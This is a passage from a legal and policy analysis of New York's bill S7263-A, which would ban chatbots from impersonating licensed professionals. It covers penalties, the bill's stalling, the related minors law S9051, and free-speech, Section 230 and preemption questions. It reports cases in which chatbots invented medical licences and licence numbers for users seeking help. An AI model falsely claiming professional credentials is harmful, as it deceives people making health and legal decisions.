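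The defence also doesn't expressly end when the company learns of the impersonation. If the company learns about Dr Lane and leaves the character up for another month, the creator's breach is still a cause of what the character says. A court could hold that the company's decision to leave it up had become the real cause, which would fit better with a ban on knowingly permitting impersonation. The drafters could have settled this by requiring operators to remove a character once they know about it.

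The defence would have been of limited use in the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026. Character.AI's model invented a North Carolina licence for the consumer groups' test character without anyone having circumvented anything. Emilie's creator described her as a doctor, but the model supplied the false Pennsylvania licence in reply to an ordinary question.

People who create characters might also be operators, if publishing a character counts as "deploying" a chatbot. A teenager who creates a doctor character for fun would then face the same maximum penalty as the company, though an attorney general seems unlikely to bring such a case.

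### Penalties instead of damages

The attorney general could ask a court to stop an operator that has broken the law or is about to, and could seek a civil penalty of up to $15,000 a day. A year-long violation could therefore cost about $5.5 million. Because the penalty depends on the number of days, not conversations, a therapist character with 46 million interactions would carry the same maximum as one with a hundred, unless a court counted each character or false claim separately. The limit is low for a large technology company, but a tenants' charity could owe up to $105,000 for a single week.

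The rewritten bill would give an injured user nothing directly. Gonzalez wrote in her March statement that people should have "the right to seek damages" from a chatbot's operator. The bill's title still refers to "liability for damages caused by a chatbot", but its provisions no longer mention damages. The attorney general could seek "such other remedies as the court may deem appropriate" and might use that phrase to ask for compensation for victims. One argument against that reading is that Gonzalez's bill on minors expressly lists damages and restitution, which S7263-A omits. A user would also have trouble persuading a court to infer a right to sue from the title, because the sponsors deleted the clause that granted one. Users could still bring claims under other law, such as negligence.

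PPC Land had described private lawsuits as a way to spread enforcement among users instead of leaving it to "a single public agency with limited resources". Under the amendment, that agency would have to choose its cases, but it could act before anyone was hurt. The amendment therefore makes the bill better at preventing impersonation but much worse at compensating people injured by it. The law firm Dechert had said that the bill's range of professions and its private right of action might expose companies to more liability than similar laws in other states. The amendment removes the private right of action but keeps the range of professions.

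The amendment made one duty riskier for honest businesses: the rule on AI notices and their font size. That rule still applies to every operator and does not depend on impersonation or knowledge. Under the February text, a florist whose notice was too small could be sued only by a customer who had lost money because of it. Under S7263-A, the state could seek $15,000 a day for "a violation of this section" even if nobody had lost anything. The attorney general would probably not pursue a florist over font size, but the sponsors could have dropped the font-size rule, as the State Bar committee had asked.

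### The psychiatrist, the assistant and the tenants' chatbot

The three invented chatbots that illustrated the February text fare very differently under S7263-A.

The ban still covers Chatbot A, the role-play character that claims to be a licensed psychiatrist and recommends a drug for panic attacks. If the company wrote the character, the company's knowledge is easy to prove. If another user wrote it, the state would need evidence of that knowledge, such as a complaint or a moderator's note, and the company would probably cite its terms of service in its defense. Liability no longer depends on how the user responds to the advice, so the company could owe a penalty even if the user ignored it. A user who took the drug and ended up in hospital would have no claim under the bill.

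The ban would not cover Chatbot B, the general assistant that says it is not a doctor and then names an illness and a dose, no matter how bad the dose is. Its operator would only have to give the AI notice. Other laws could still apply. Iowa and at least seven other states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Iowa's suit alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, as Gioino reports in *As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action* (2026). New York's ban would cover B if a clinic deployed it under the name of an invented doctor and it posed as that doctor.

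Chatbot C, the non-profit's tool that drafts a tenant's answer to an eviction petition, has never claimed to be a lawyer, so the ban does not apply to it. Whether choosing a defence for a tenant counts as practising law no longer matters under the bill, but it still matters under the Judiciary Law. If the chatbot once told a tenant "as your attorney, I advise you to sign", the non-profit would be liable only if it knew the chatbot did this and let it continue. Nori had asked for protection for such tools, and S7263-A largely provides it, though it does not mention non-profits.

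### What the Business Council got

The Business Council's first request was an exemption for AI that professionals use or directly supervise, which the sponsors did not add. Few such tools need it now that the ban covers only impersonation, but it would still have helped with one common product, a hospital chatbot that answers patients' messages under their doctor's name with her consent. Such a chatbot may be impersonating an "actual" practitioner. The hospital can say that the message is the doctor's if she reads each reply before it goes out, but the bill does not specify whether her general approval of the system is enough.

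The council got most of its second request, a ban aimed at impersonation, but the sponsors did not adopt the council's wording. They kept the comparison with a natural person, so a court would still have to consult the licensing laws.

The council wanted more protection for operators that honestly disclose that their product is AI, but the new wording gives them less. It omits the word "merely" from the clause on notices, which removes the argument that a notice combined with other precautions might be enough. An honest operator loses little from this change because it has not impersonated anyone.

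The sponsors also declined to create a safe harbor for chatbots that identify themselves as AI, claim no licence and refer users to a professional. The narrower ban has nearly the same effect for chatbots that always do these things. If a chatbot usually does them but sometimes claims a licence, its operator would have to rely on its own lack of knowledge or on the user's circumvention.

The amendments made two changes that were not on the council's list. They ended private lawsuits, meeting CTA's main objection, and protected operators by adding the word "knowingly."

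### The last week of the session

The Assembly moved its bill from the Committee on Consumer Affairs and Protection to the Committee on Science and Technology, which made both sets of changes, according to the New York State Senate's text of A6545-C. The bill reached third reading on 1 June. By then it had 36 co-sponsors, according to the New York State Assembly's *A06545 Summary*. Together with Zaccaro, they made up about a quarter of the chamber's 150 members and included Republicans. The Senate version had four sponsors, all Democrats.

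Both chambers now had the same text ready for a vote, and S7263-A had been in its final form for longer than the required three days. Neither chamber voted. On Friday 5 June, the last day of the session, the Senate sent the bill back to the Rules Committee, as it had in June 2025. LegiScan's history lists no reason for the move, and neither sponsor appears to have given one.

SRC Law Offices' *2026 New York State Legislative Session Comes to an End* (2026) reports that the late state budget left little time for anything else. The two chambers passed 759 bills, down from 865 in 2025 and the fewest since 2020. The shortage of time helps explain why many bills failed, but it doesn't explain why S7263-A did, since other AI bills passed in the same week.

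The closest comparison is S9051, Gonzalez's bill on chatbots and minors, which had left her committee on the same day in February. According to FastDemocracy, she amended it on 1 June, six days after S7263-A. Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* reports that the Senate passed it unanimously that Thursday and the Assembly voted for it on Friday. It passed despite the late amendment and despite opposition from the Business Council, whose 9 May memo, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, called it "not a workable regulatory framework".

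S9051 had stronger backing than S7263-A. *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that campaigned for S9051, says Attorney General Letitia James was involved in drafting the bill. S9051 also concerned children, and 2026 was an election year. These advantages may be why it got time on the floor and S7263-A did not, but nobody involved has said so.

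### The law on minors and its supposed rule on therapy

City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* reported in June that S9051 would stop chatbots from engaging in "unsupervised therapy" with minors. The New York State Senate's final text, S9051-B, does not contain the word "therapy" or any exception for chatbots that a clinician supervises. The Senate's previous version, S9051-A, did not contain the word either.

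The law instead bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, and several of these bans would make chatbot therapy very difficult. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, or that it has a "professional relationship, or an authority figure role" with the user. It may not ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. It may not use what the user said about their health more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session, so it could not follow up on last week's panic attack. It also may not encourage the user to avoid licensed professionals. A chatbot could still answer a 15-year-old's question about how panic attacks work.

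This law is in some ways stricter than S7263-A on chatbots that pose as professionals. It does not limit "professional relationship" to a list of professions, so it would cover a chatbot that poses as a teenager's dietitian or accountant. An operator can be liable without knowing what the chatbot said, and it has no defence if a user circumvented its safeguards. The penalty is up to $25,000 for each violation, and the attorney general can also seek damages, restitution and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. A company could argue that the law bans "design features" and that one stray answer is not a feature, but that argument would be difficult for an app that lets users search for psychiatrists.

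The law also gives adult New Yorkers the same protection as children if the operator has not checked their age. An operator may offer the banned features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. From 1 January 2027, Emilie could not tell an adult whose age had not been checked that he was her patient.

S7263-A would have added protection for adults whose age the company has verified. It would also have covered chatbots that do not use generative AI, and customer-service chatbots, such as a clinic's booking chatbot that calls itself a nurse. The law on minors exempts customer-service chatbots that cannot discuss anything else.

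Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051-B on 28 October, six days before the election. Courts may have trouble with some of its terms, such as "flattery", which the law bans without defining. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

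An early version of S9051, Gonzalez's other chatbot bill, let individuals sue for damages, according to BillTrack50, but the final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general. S7263 was also rewritten to replace private lawsuits with enforcement by the attorney general, but it still did not get a vote.

### Toys, training data and prices

The other chatbot bill to pass in June imposes a five-year moratorium on toys that contain AI companion chatbots. Hochul signed it on 24 November, according to a Toy Association notice carried by Targeted News Service. The bill bans making, distributing and selling such toys for children 12 and under. It takes effect after 90 days, too late to cover Christmas sales. Hughes (2026) reports in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* that violators face penalties of up to $15,000 a day. S7263-A has the same maximum penalty.

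Legislators also approved several AI bills unrelated to chatbots posing as professionals. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* describes a bill that makes developers disclose the data they use to train generative AI, a ban on using personal data to set individual prices, and a duty on larger employers to report how AI affects jobs. Another bill requires news organisations to disclose their use of generative AI. Unlike S7263, the training-data bill passed both chambers, although it had drawn one vote against it in Gonzalez's committee in February and S7263 had drawn none.

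S7263-A never reached Hochul, so she cannot sign it or negotiate changes to it. She has until the end of the year to decide on the bills that the Legislature passed in June. If she negotiates changes to a bill she signs, the Legislature then enacts those changes as a "chapter amendment".

### December 2026 and the next term

The New York State Senate's page for S7263-A lists the bill as in the Rules Committee. The Assembly's last recorded action on A6545-C is the third reading of 1 June. The two versions will lapse unless both chambers pass the bill in a special session before the end of December. A new bill would have to start again in committee in January 2027, and Zaccaro would have to collect his co-sponsors again.

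By early December, neither Gonzalez nor Zaccaro appeared to have announced a plan to reintroduce the bill. In October, *New York still needs more AI regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) turned to the chatbot and data-centre bills then waiting for the governor's signature. Hochul has promised to propose new AI measures in her State of the State address in January, including independent experts inside AI companies and a requirement that humans stay in control. As Hughes describes them, these proposals concern the most advanced models, not chatbots that claim professional licences.

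If the sponsors reintroduce the text of S7263-A, they will have to reconcile it with the law on minors, which will be in force by then. The operator of a chatbot that poses as a psychiatrist to an adult of unverified age could owe $25,000 for each violation under that law and up to $15,000 a day under S7263-A. S7263-A does not specify whether the state could collect both.

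## Free speech, platform immunity and federal law

If the sponsors reintroduce either version in 2027 and it passes, operators could challenge it as a restriction on free speech. They could also argue that it conflicts with Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, or that some newer federal rule displaces it. The ban on impersonation in S7263-A would probably survive a free speech challenge in most cases. The ban on advice in S7263 has a reasonable chance of surviving one under the law that federal courts in New York now apply, but that law is under appeal and doesn't fit chatbots well.

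### What courts make of professional speech

American courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech based on its content. The state must then prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test. If a law restricts speech without regard to its content, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the state needs an important interest and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law aimed at conduct that only incidentally affects speech is easier still to defend. Licensing laws are hard to classify because lawyers and therapists do much of their work by talking.

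Some lower courts used to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection. The Supreme Court refused to recognise that category in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as *NIFLA*. The case concerned a California law that required pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to give their clients certain notices. The court sided with the centres by five votes to four. It left two exceptions, which allow states to require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech and to regulate professional conduct even when that incidentally involves speech.

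In *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Supreme Court applied *NIFLA* to therapy. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, a practice known as conversion therapy. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, argued that the ban restricted her speech. The lower courts had called the therapy professional conduct and required only a rational basis for the law. On 31 March 2026, the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. In an opinion by Justice Gorsuch, it held that the law, as applied to talk therapy, discriminated by viewpoint, because Chiles could support a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to avoid one. The court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny.

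After *Chiles*, New York could not easily defend S7263's ban on advice as a rule about conduct. Justice Gorsuch wrote that speech does not become conduct just because a state calls it a "treatment". A chatbot that names an illness has only produced words. But the ban does not favour a viewpoint, since it would apply equally to an unlicensed chatbot that recommends surgery and one that advises against it. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a content-based law without viewpoint discrimination would raise "a different and more difficult question", and suggested that strict scrutiny may not suit many such laws in health care.

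Gorsuch also rejected Colorado's comparison with medical licensing, writing that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications a person needs before practising. New York's licensing laws fit that description well. In defending the bill, the state could use this to distinguish them from Colorado's ban, which restricted what people who already had licences could say.

In the other passage, Gorsuch says that malpractice suits leave room for protected speech because the plaintiff must prove both an injury and a breach of the duty of care. S7263 requires the injury but not the breach, so an operator could owe damages for advice that a competent doctor would have given.

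Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, thought Colorado was regulating medical practice and warned that the ruling "opens a dangerous can of worms", according to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law*. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) also expected the ruling to affect other laws on medical practice.

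### Upsolve and the one-page form

The most relevant case for S7263 is a challenge to New York's own ban on legal advice by people who are not lawyers. Debt collection accounts for about a quarter of the lawsuits in the state's courts. In 70 to 90 per cent of these cases, the person sued never responds and loses by default, even though many of the claims have no merit. The state offers a one-page form where people can tick their defences, but some of the boxes use legal terms such as "statute of limitations" and "laches".

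Upsolve, a non-profit, planned to train volunteers to explain the form for free. One of them was John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx whose parishioners often asked him for help with such lawsuits. The volunteers would follow a 12-page guide, ask each client a set of questions and advise them which boxes to tick. Clients would sign a statement acknowledging that the volunteers were not lawyers. Upsolve and the state agreed that this would still be unauthorized practice of law.

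*Dacey*, the 1967 case about a book of probate forms, left some doubt about how much help with a form counts as practising law. In *Upsolve*, both sides accepted that telling one person which boxes to tick counts, even if the adviser is unpaid, drafts nothing and never goes to court. A chatbot that chooses a tenant's defences for an eviction case gives at least that much help.

Upsolve sued in January 2022. In May, Judge Paul Crotty barred the state from enforcing its rules against the programme while the case continued. He found that the rules depended on the content of speech and would probably fail strict scrutiny. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Preliminarily Enjoins New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* doubted at the time that the order would survive an appeal. The volunteers worked under the injunction for more than three years.

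The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, lifted the injunction on 9 September 2025 in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James*. Its decisions bind the trial judges who would hear a challenge to S7263. The court agreed with Crotty that applying the rules to advice restricts speech. The attorney general had argued that the state was regulating the mental work of applying law to facts, which happens before anybody speaks. The court answered that the state would presumably not prosecute a volunteer who worked out the advice but kept it to himself.

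But the court held that the rules are content-neutral, so intermediate scrutiny applied. The rules cover advice to a particular client, whatever the advice, and apply equally to people who advise creditors and people who advise debtors. Anyone may discuss the law in general or publish a guide to it. The court left open whether drafting pleadings or appearing in court counts as speech.

On 5 March 2026, a different trial judge dismissed the case. Kaplan (2026), in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order*, found that the rules protect people from ignorant or dishonest advisers and restrict little more speech than they need to. Upsolve could put its whole training guide online, including the advice on when to tick each box, as long as nobody applied it to a particular person's case. The clients' signed statement did not change the result, because the licensing rules have no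 exception for advisers who admit they are not lawyers.

On 30 March, the day before it decided *Chiles*, the Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's appeal from the 2025 decision (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit*, 2026). The refusal is weak evidence of the justices' views, because Upsolve's own lawyers had already told the court that Kaplan's dismissal seemed to make that appeal moot (McNamara and Sanz, *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners*, 2026).

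Upsolve has appealed against the dismissal, and the case is back at the Second Circuit. In *Amicus Brief*, written for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Shapiro and Burrus argue that the state must produce evidence that such advice does harm, which Kaplan did not require. Berry and Greenberg (2026), in *Upsolve v. James*, a filing from the libertarian Cato Institute, object to the 2025 ruling because, they say, the rules plainly depend on content, since a volunteer may advise a debtor on managing money but commits a crime by advising on the law.

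That objection has some force after *Chiles*. Gorsuch relied on an earlier case in which the government threatened to prosecute people for giving terrorist groups expert advice, including advice on international law. The court treated that threat as a content-based restriction. The *Upsolve* judges could reply that New York lets anyone who qualifies give any legal advice, so the state is not choosing among ideas. Kagan's concurrence would support that answer, but only Sotomayor joined it.

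### Whether the ban on advice could survive

The state would begin with an advantage in defending S7263 as applied to chatbots that give individual legal advice. The bill borrows rules that the Second Circuit has called content neutral and that Kaplan has held pass intermediate scrutiny when applied to human volunteers. Institute for Justice's *Nonprofit Working to Help New Yorkers Fight Debt Collection Lawsuits* (2026), from the law firm representing Upsolve, quotes Sanz saying that New Yorkers already get such advice from "bartenders, barbers, and even chatbots". Sanz meant that Upsolve's trained volunteers are a modest addition, but the state could use the same comparison to defend the bill, since it is hard to see why a state that may stop a trained pastor from giving legal advice could not also stop a chatbot with no training.

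Part of Kaplan's reasoning does not apply to chatbots, however. He described the rules as a restriction rather than an outright prohibition because people can study, pass the examinations and then say what they like. A chatbot cannot qualify that way, so the February version of S7263 would be close to an outright prohibition on tailored advice from chatbots. The state could answer that a licensed professional may use a chatbot and give the advice, but a tenant writing to a chatbot at midnight would still have to find a lawyer.

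Kaplan's distinction between publishing a guide and applying it is also harder to use for software. Suppose Upsolve turns its guide into a chatbot that asks, "Did you ever borrow money from this company?" and tells a user who answers no which box to tick. Printing the same rule in a pamphlet would be lawful, but a volunteer who applied it in person would be breaking the law. The chatbot gives fixed advice like the pamphlet but applies it to one person's answers like the volunteer, so a court could reasonably compare it with either. A general assistant that weighs the facts and drafts an argument looks much more like the volunteer.

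The wording of S7263 creates a separate risk. The Second Circuit relied on people's freedom to discuss law generally, but the bill refers to any "substantive response, information, or advice". If a court applied the comparison with a natural person to all of those words, chatbots could still give general information and the bill would stay close to *Upsolve*. If the phrase reached further than the licensing laws do, the bill would lose the feature that made those laws acceptable. Oliver Roberts warned in March that the bill's undefined terms invited First Amendment challenges.

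For mental health, the state can cite *Brokamp v. James* (2023), in which the Second Circuit upheld New York's licensing of counsellors after a challenge by a Virginia counsellor who wanted to treat New Yorkers online. That ruling depended on a definition limited to counselling in an organised setting to treat a disorder, which may not cover an app that consoles a user after a bad day. The licence was also fairly easy for Brokamp to get because she already held one in Virginia, whereas the app's operator has no equivalent application to file.

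Courts elsewhere have been less willing to defer to states. In *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), the Fifth Circuit treated a Texas rule against veterinary advice by telephone or email as a restriction on speech. In *Richwine v. Matuszak* (2025), the Seventh Circuit found that an Indiana licensing law failed even intermediate scrutiny when the state applied it to a "death doula", who advises dying people and their families. McNamara and Sanz say both courts made the state produce evidence.

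If the Second Circuit adopts that requirement in *Upsolve*, the strength of New York's case for S7263 would vary widely by profession. In experiments, people using a chatbot often failed to identify an illness, although they chose the next step about as well as people without one. There is much less evidence on legal advice to the public, and nobody seems to have documented harm from chatbots posing as land surveyors. The narrower list of professions that the State Bar committee asked for would also make the bill easier to defend in court.

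### Why a false licence gets less protection

S7263-A would be easier to defend because it does not restrict the advice itself. A chatbot could recommend the same drug or legal defence as before, provided it did not pose as a doctor or lawyer. The public would lose only a false statement about who is speaking. The Supreme Court repeated in *Chiles* that fraud is one of the few kinds of speech that states have traditionally restricted without strict scrutiny. Courts also do not protect misleading commercial claims, and an app that attracts users with a chatbot posing as a psychiatrist could be described as making such a claim.

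In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Xavier Alvarez had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. The court rejected the government's argument that false statements in general deserve no First Amendment protection. The main opinion distinguished the medals law from laws against lying to obtain money or other benefits and from laws against impersonating government officials.

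An operator could cite *Alvarez* against S7263-A, which does not require that the chatbot deceived anyone, that a user relied on the claim or that the operator gained by it. But a licence differs from the medal in *Alvarez* because people rely on it when deciding whether to take a drug or sign a document. That gives the state a better reason to prohibit the lie before anybody is hurt. The requirement that the operator "knowingly" permit the impersonation also helps the state's case, since the bill would not apply to companies that did not know what their models were claiming.

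The ban is weakest when applied to fiction, where a chatbot's claim to be a surgeon deceives nobody. The comparison with a natural person should already exclude such cases, but the sponsors could remove any doubt by limiting the ban to claims likely to mislead. Roberts put that condition on the use of protected titles in the narrower law he proposed.

A court could also strike down the ban as applied to fiction and leave the rest in place. That ruling would do little to help an operator like the one that hosted "Emilie", the character that gave a Pennsylvania investigator a false licence number. Emilie was answering a direct question from a man who had described symptoms of depression.

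Both versions of the bill require a notice telling users that they are talking to an AI. That statement is factual and uncontroversial, so it fits one of the exceptions in *NIFLA*. But the court in *NIFLA* also struck down a notice requirement for unlicensed centres as unduly burdensome. The notice had to stand out from the text around it, and the court imagined a two-word billboard surrounded by a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages. The bill's font-size rule would impose a similar burden for no obvious benefit.

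### Whether a chatbot's words are speech at all

All of this assumes that the First Amendment covers what a chatbot produces. The first prominent ruling on that point came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies over her son's death. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbot's words were protected speech. Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Florida refused in May 2025, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Courthouse News. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system that generates a chatbot's replies.

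Character Technologies had compared chatbots with other media that courts protect, such as video games. Conway thought the company had not explained how they were similar. Garcia's lawyers argued that speech requires a human who intends to convey something. They cited a 1980s case in which the owners of Blackie, a performing "talking cat", challenged a city's business licence rules, and the court saw no need to recognise the cat's right to free speech. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that Character Technologies called the comparison with Blackie "misplaced".

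Conway's ruling was narrower than many accounts suggest. She said only that she was not prepared to hold that the output is speech "at this stage", a qualification that Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) emphasises. The Free Speech Center reported that she also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech". AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that she was wrong to doubt that a chatbot's words count as speech. The free speech group FIRE called her analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, which does not bind judges in New York.

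New York would be unwise to count on courts deciding that chatbots' output is not speech and that users have no right to receive it, though both versions of the bill would easily survive a free speech challenge if they did. The Second Circuit asks whether a law applies because somebody communicated a message, and S7263 applies because a chatbot gave a response, information or advice. People also wrote the instructions that shape a chatbot's answers, and other people want to read those answers.

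Users' right to receive information would help opponents of the February version much more than opponents of the May version. A tenant has an obvious interest in hearing which defences might apply to her case. It is hard to see what legitimate interest a user would have in receiving an invented licence number, unless the user knows it is part of a story.

### Section 230 and words from a model

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, when the typical problem was a website full of users' messages. The statute bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information. States may not impose liability that conflicts with Section 230. If a user posts on a forum that he is a doctor and recommends a harmful dose, the forum is normally immune.

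A language model's reply is different because no user wrote it. When Character.AI's model invented a North Carolina licence for the consumer groups' test character, the false claim came from the company's own product, so the company was at least partly responsible for creating it. Justice Gorsuch similarly suggested during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 that Section 230 does not protect AI that generates its own content.

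Operators could reply that a chatbot's output comes partly from other people, because the model learns from text they wrote and answers prompts that users supply. If a user pastes in a doctor's letter and asks for a summary, much of the reply comes from somebody else. But courts have generally asked whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit denied immunity to a housing website for questions that required users to state unlawful preferences, but protected it for what users wrote in an open comments box. A model that turns a list of symptoms into a diagnosis has itself added the content that S7263 covers.

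Section 230 is hard to apply to personas written by users. A user might name a character "Dr Lane" and write a greeting that claims a psychiatric licence. If the app only displays those words, it is acting much like a forum that hosts users' posts, and Section 230 could prevent the state from penalising the company even after a complaint. Once a conversation starts, the model writes new sentences that repeat or extend the claim. A court might hold the company responsible for those sentences but not for the greeting, although a user would see both in the same window.

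A user wrote Emilie's profile, and the model supplied the licence number. Under S7263-A, the state would therefore have a stronger case if it relied on what such a character said in conversation rather than on its profile.

Section 230 could also help the businesses the bill targets. If a dental clinic's website chatbot runs on another company's model and calls itself a dentist, the clinic could argue that the words came from the model's developer, which is "another" provider. Both versions of the bill exclude developers that license their technology, so if the argument succeeded, nobody would be liable. The argument should fail if the clinic told the chatbot to act as a dentist, because the clinic then helped create the statement. It has a better chance if the clinic gave proper instructions and the model did not follow them.

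Two well-known 2025 rulings did little to settle these questions. In Garcia's case, Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment and did not ask Conway to dismiss the suit under Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia judge ruled in May 2025 against a radio host who had sued over a false claim, generated by ChatGPT, that he had embezzled money. The judge decided the case on ordinary defamation grounds, including that the journalist who received the claim had not believed it, and did not need to consider immunity.

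### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. Its suggested grounds for suing were that such laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules. It also directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and other agencies to look for ways to override them.

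An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or some other federal law overrides it. The task force has nothing to challenge until S7263 passes, and the grounds for a challenge would then depend heavily on which version became law. The order singles out state laws that make AI systems change "truthful outputs". The February version would fit that description because it would penalise an operator even for a correct diagnosis.

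The order asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state laws that require changes to truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. That theory would not support a challenge to the May version, which concerns false statements about a licence, such as a chatbot's false claim to be a psychologist. The commission had already penalised DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer".

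Congress has much more power than the president to override state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Such proposals often exempt laws that apply to everyone. Such an exemption would protect the Education Law's rules on unlicensed practice, which New York could still try to apply to a chatbot company, as Pennsylvania has done with its own medical licensing law. S7263 would be more likely to be overridden because it applies only to chatbots. The sponsors could argue that it merely holds chatbots to the standard for people, but the notice, with its font-size requirement, and the penalties would be new burdens on one technology.

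Whether a federal override would displace S7263 depends on its wording. An override limited to state rules on catastrophic risk would not affect either version, since a chatbot posing as a therapist is not that kind of risk. An override of all state rules on how AI models behave could displace both. If Congress included an exception for consumer protection or professional licensing, the May version would more plausibly qualify because it is closer to an ordinary law against false credentials.
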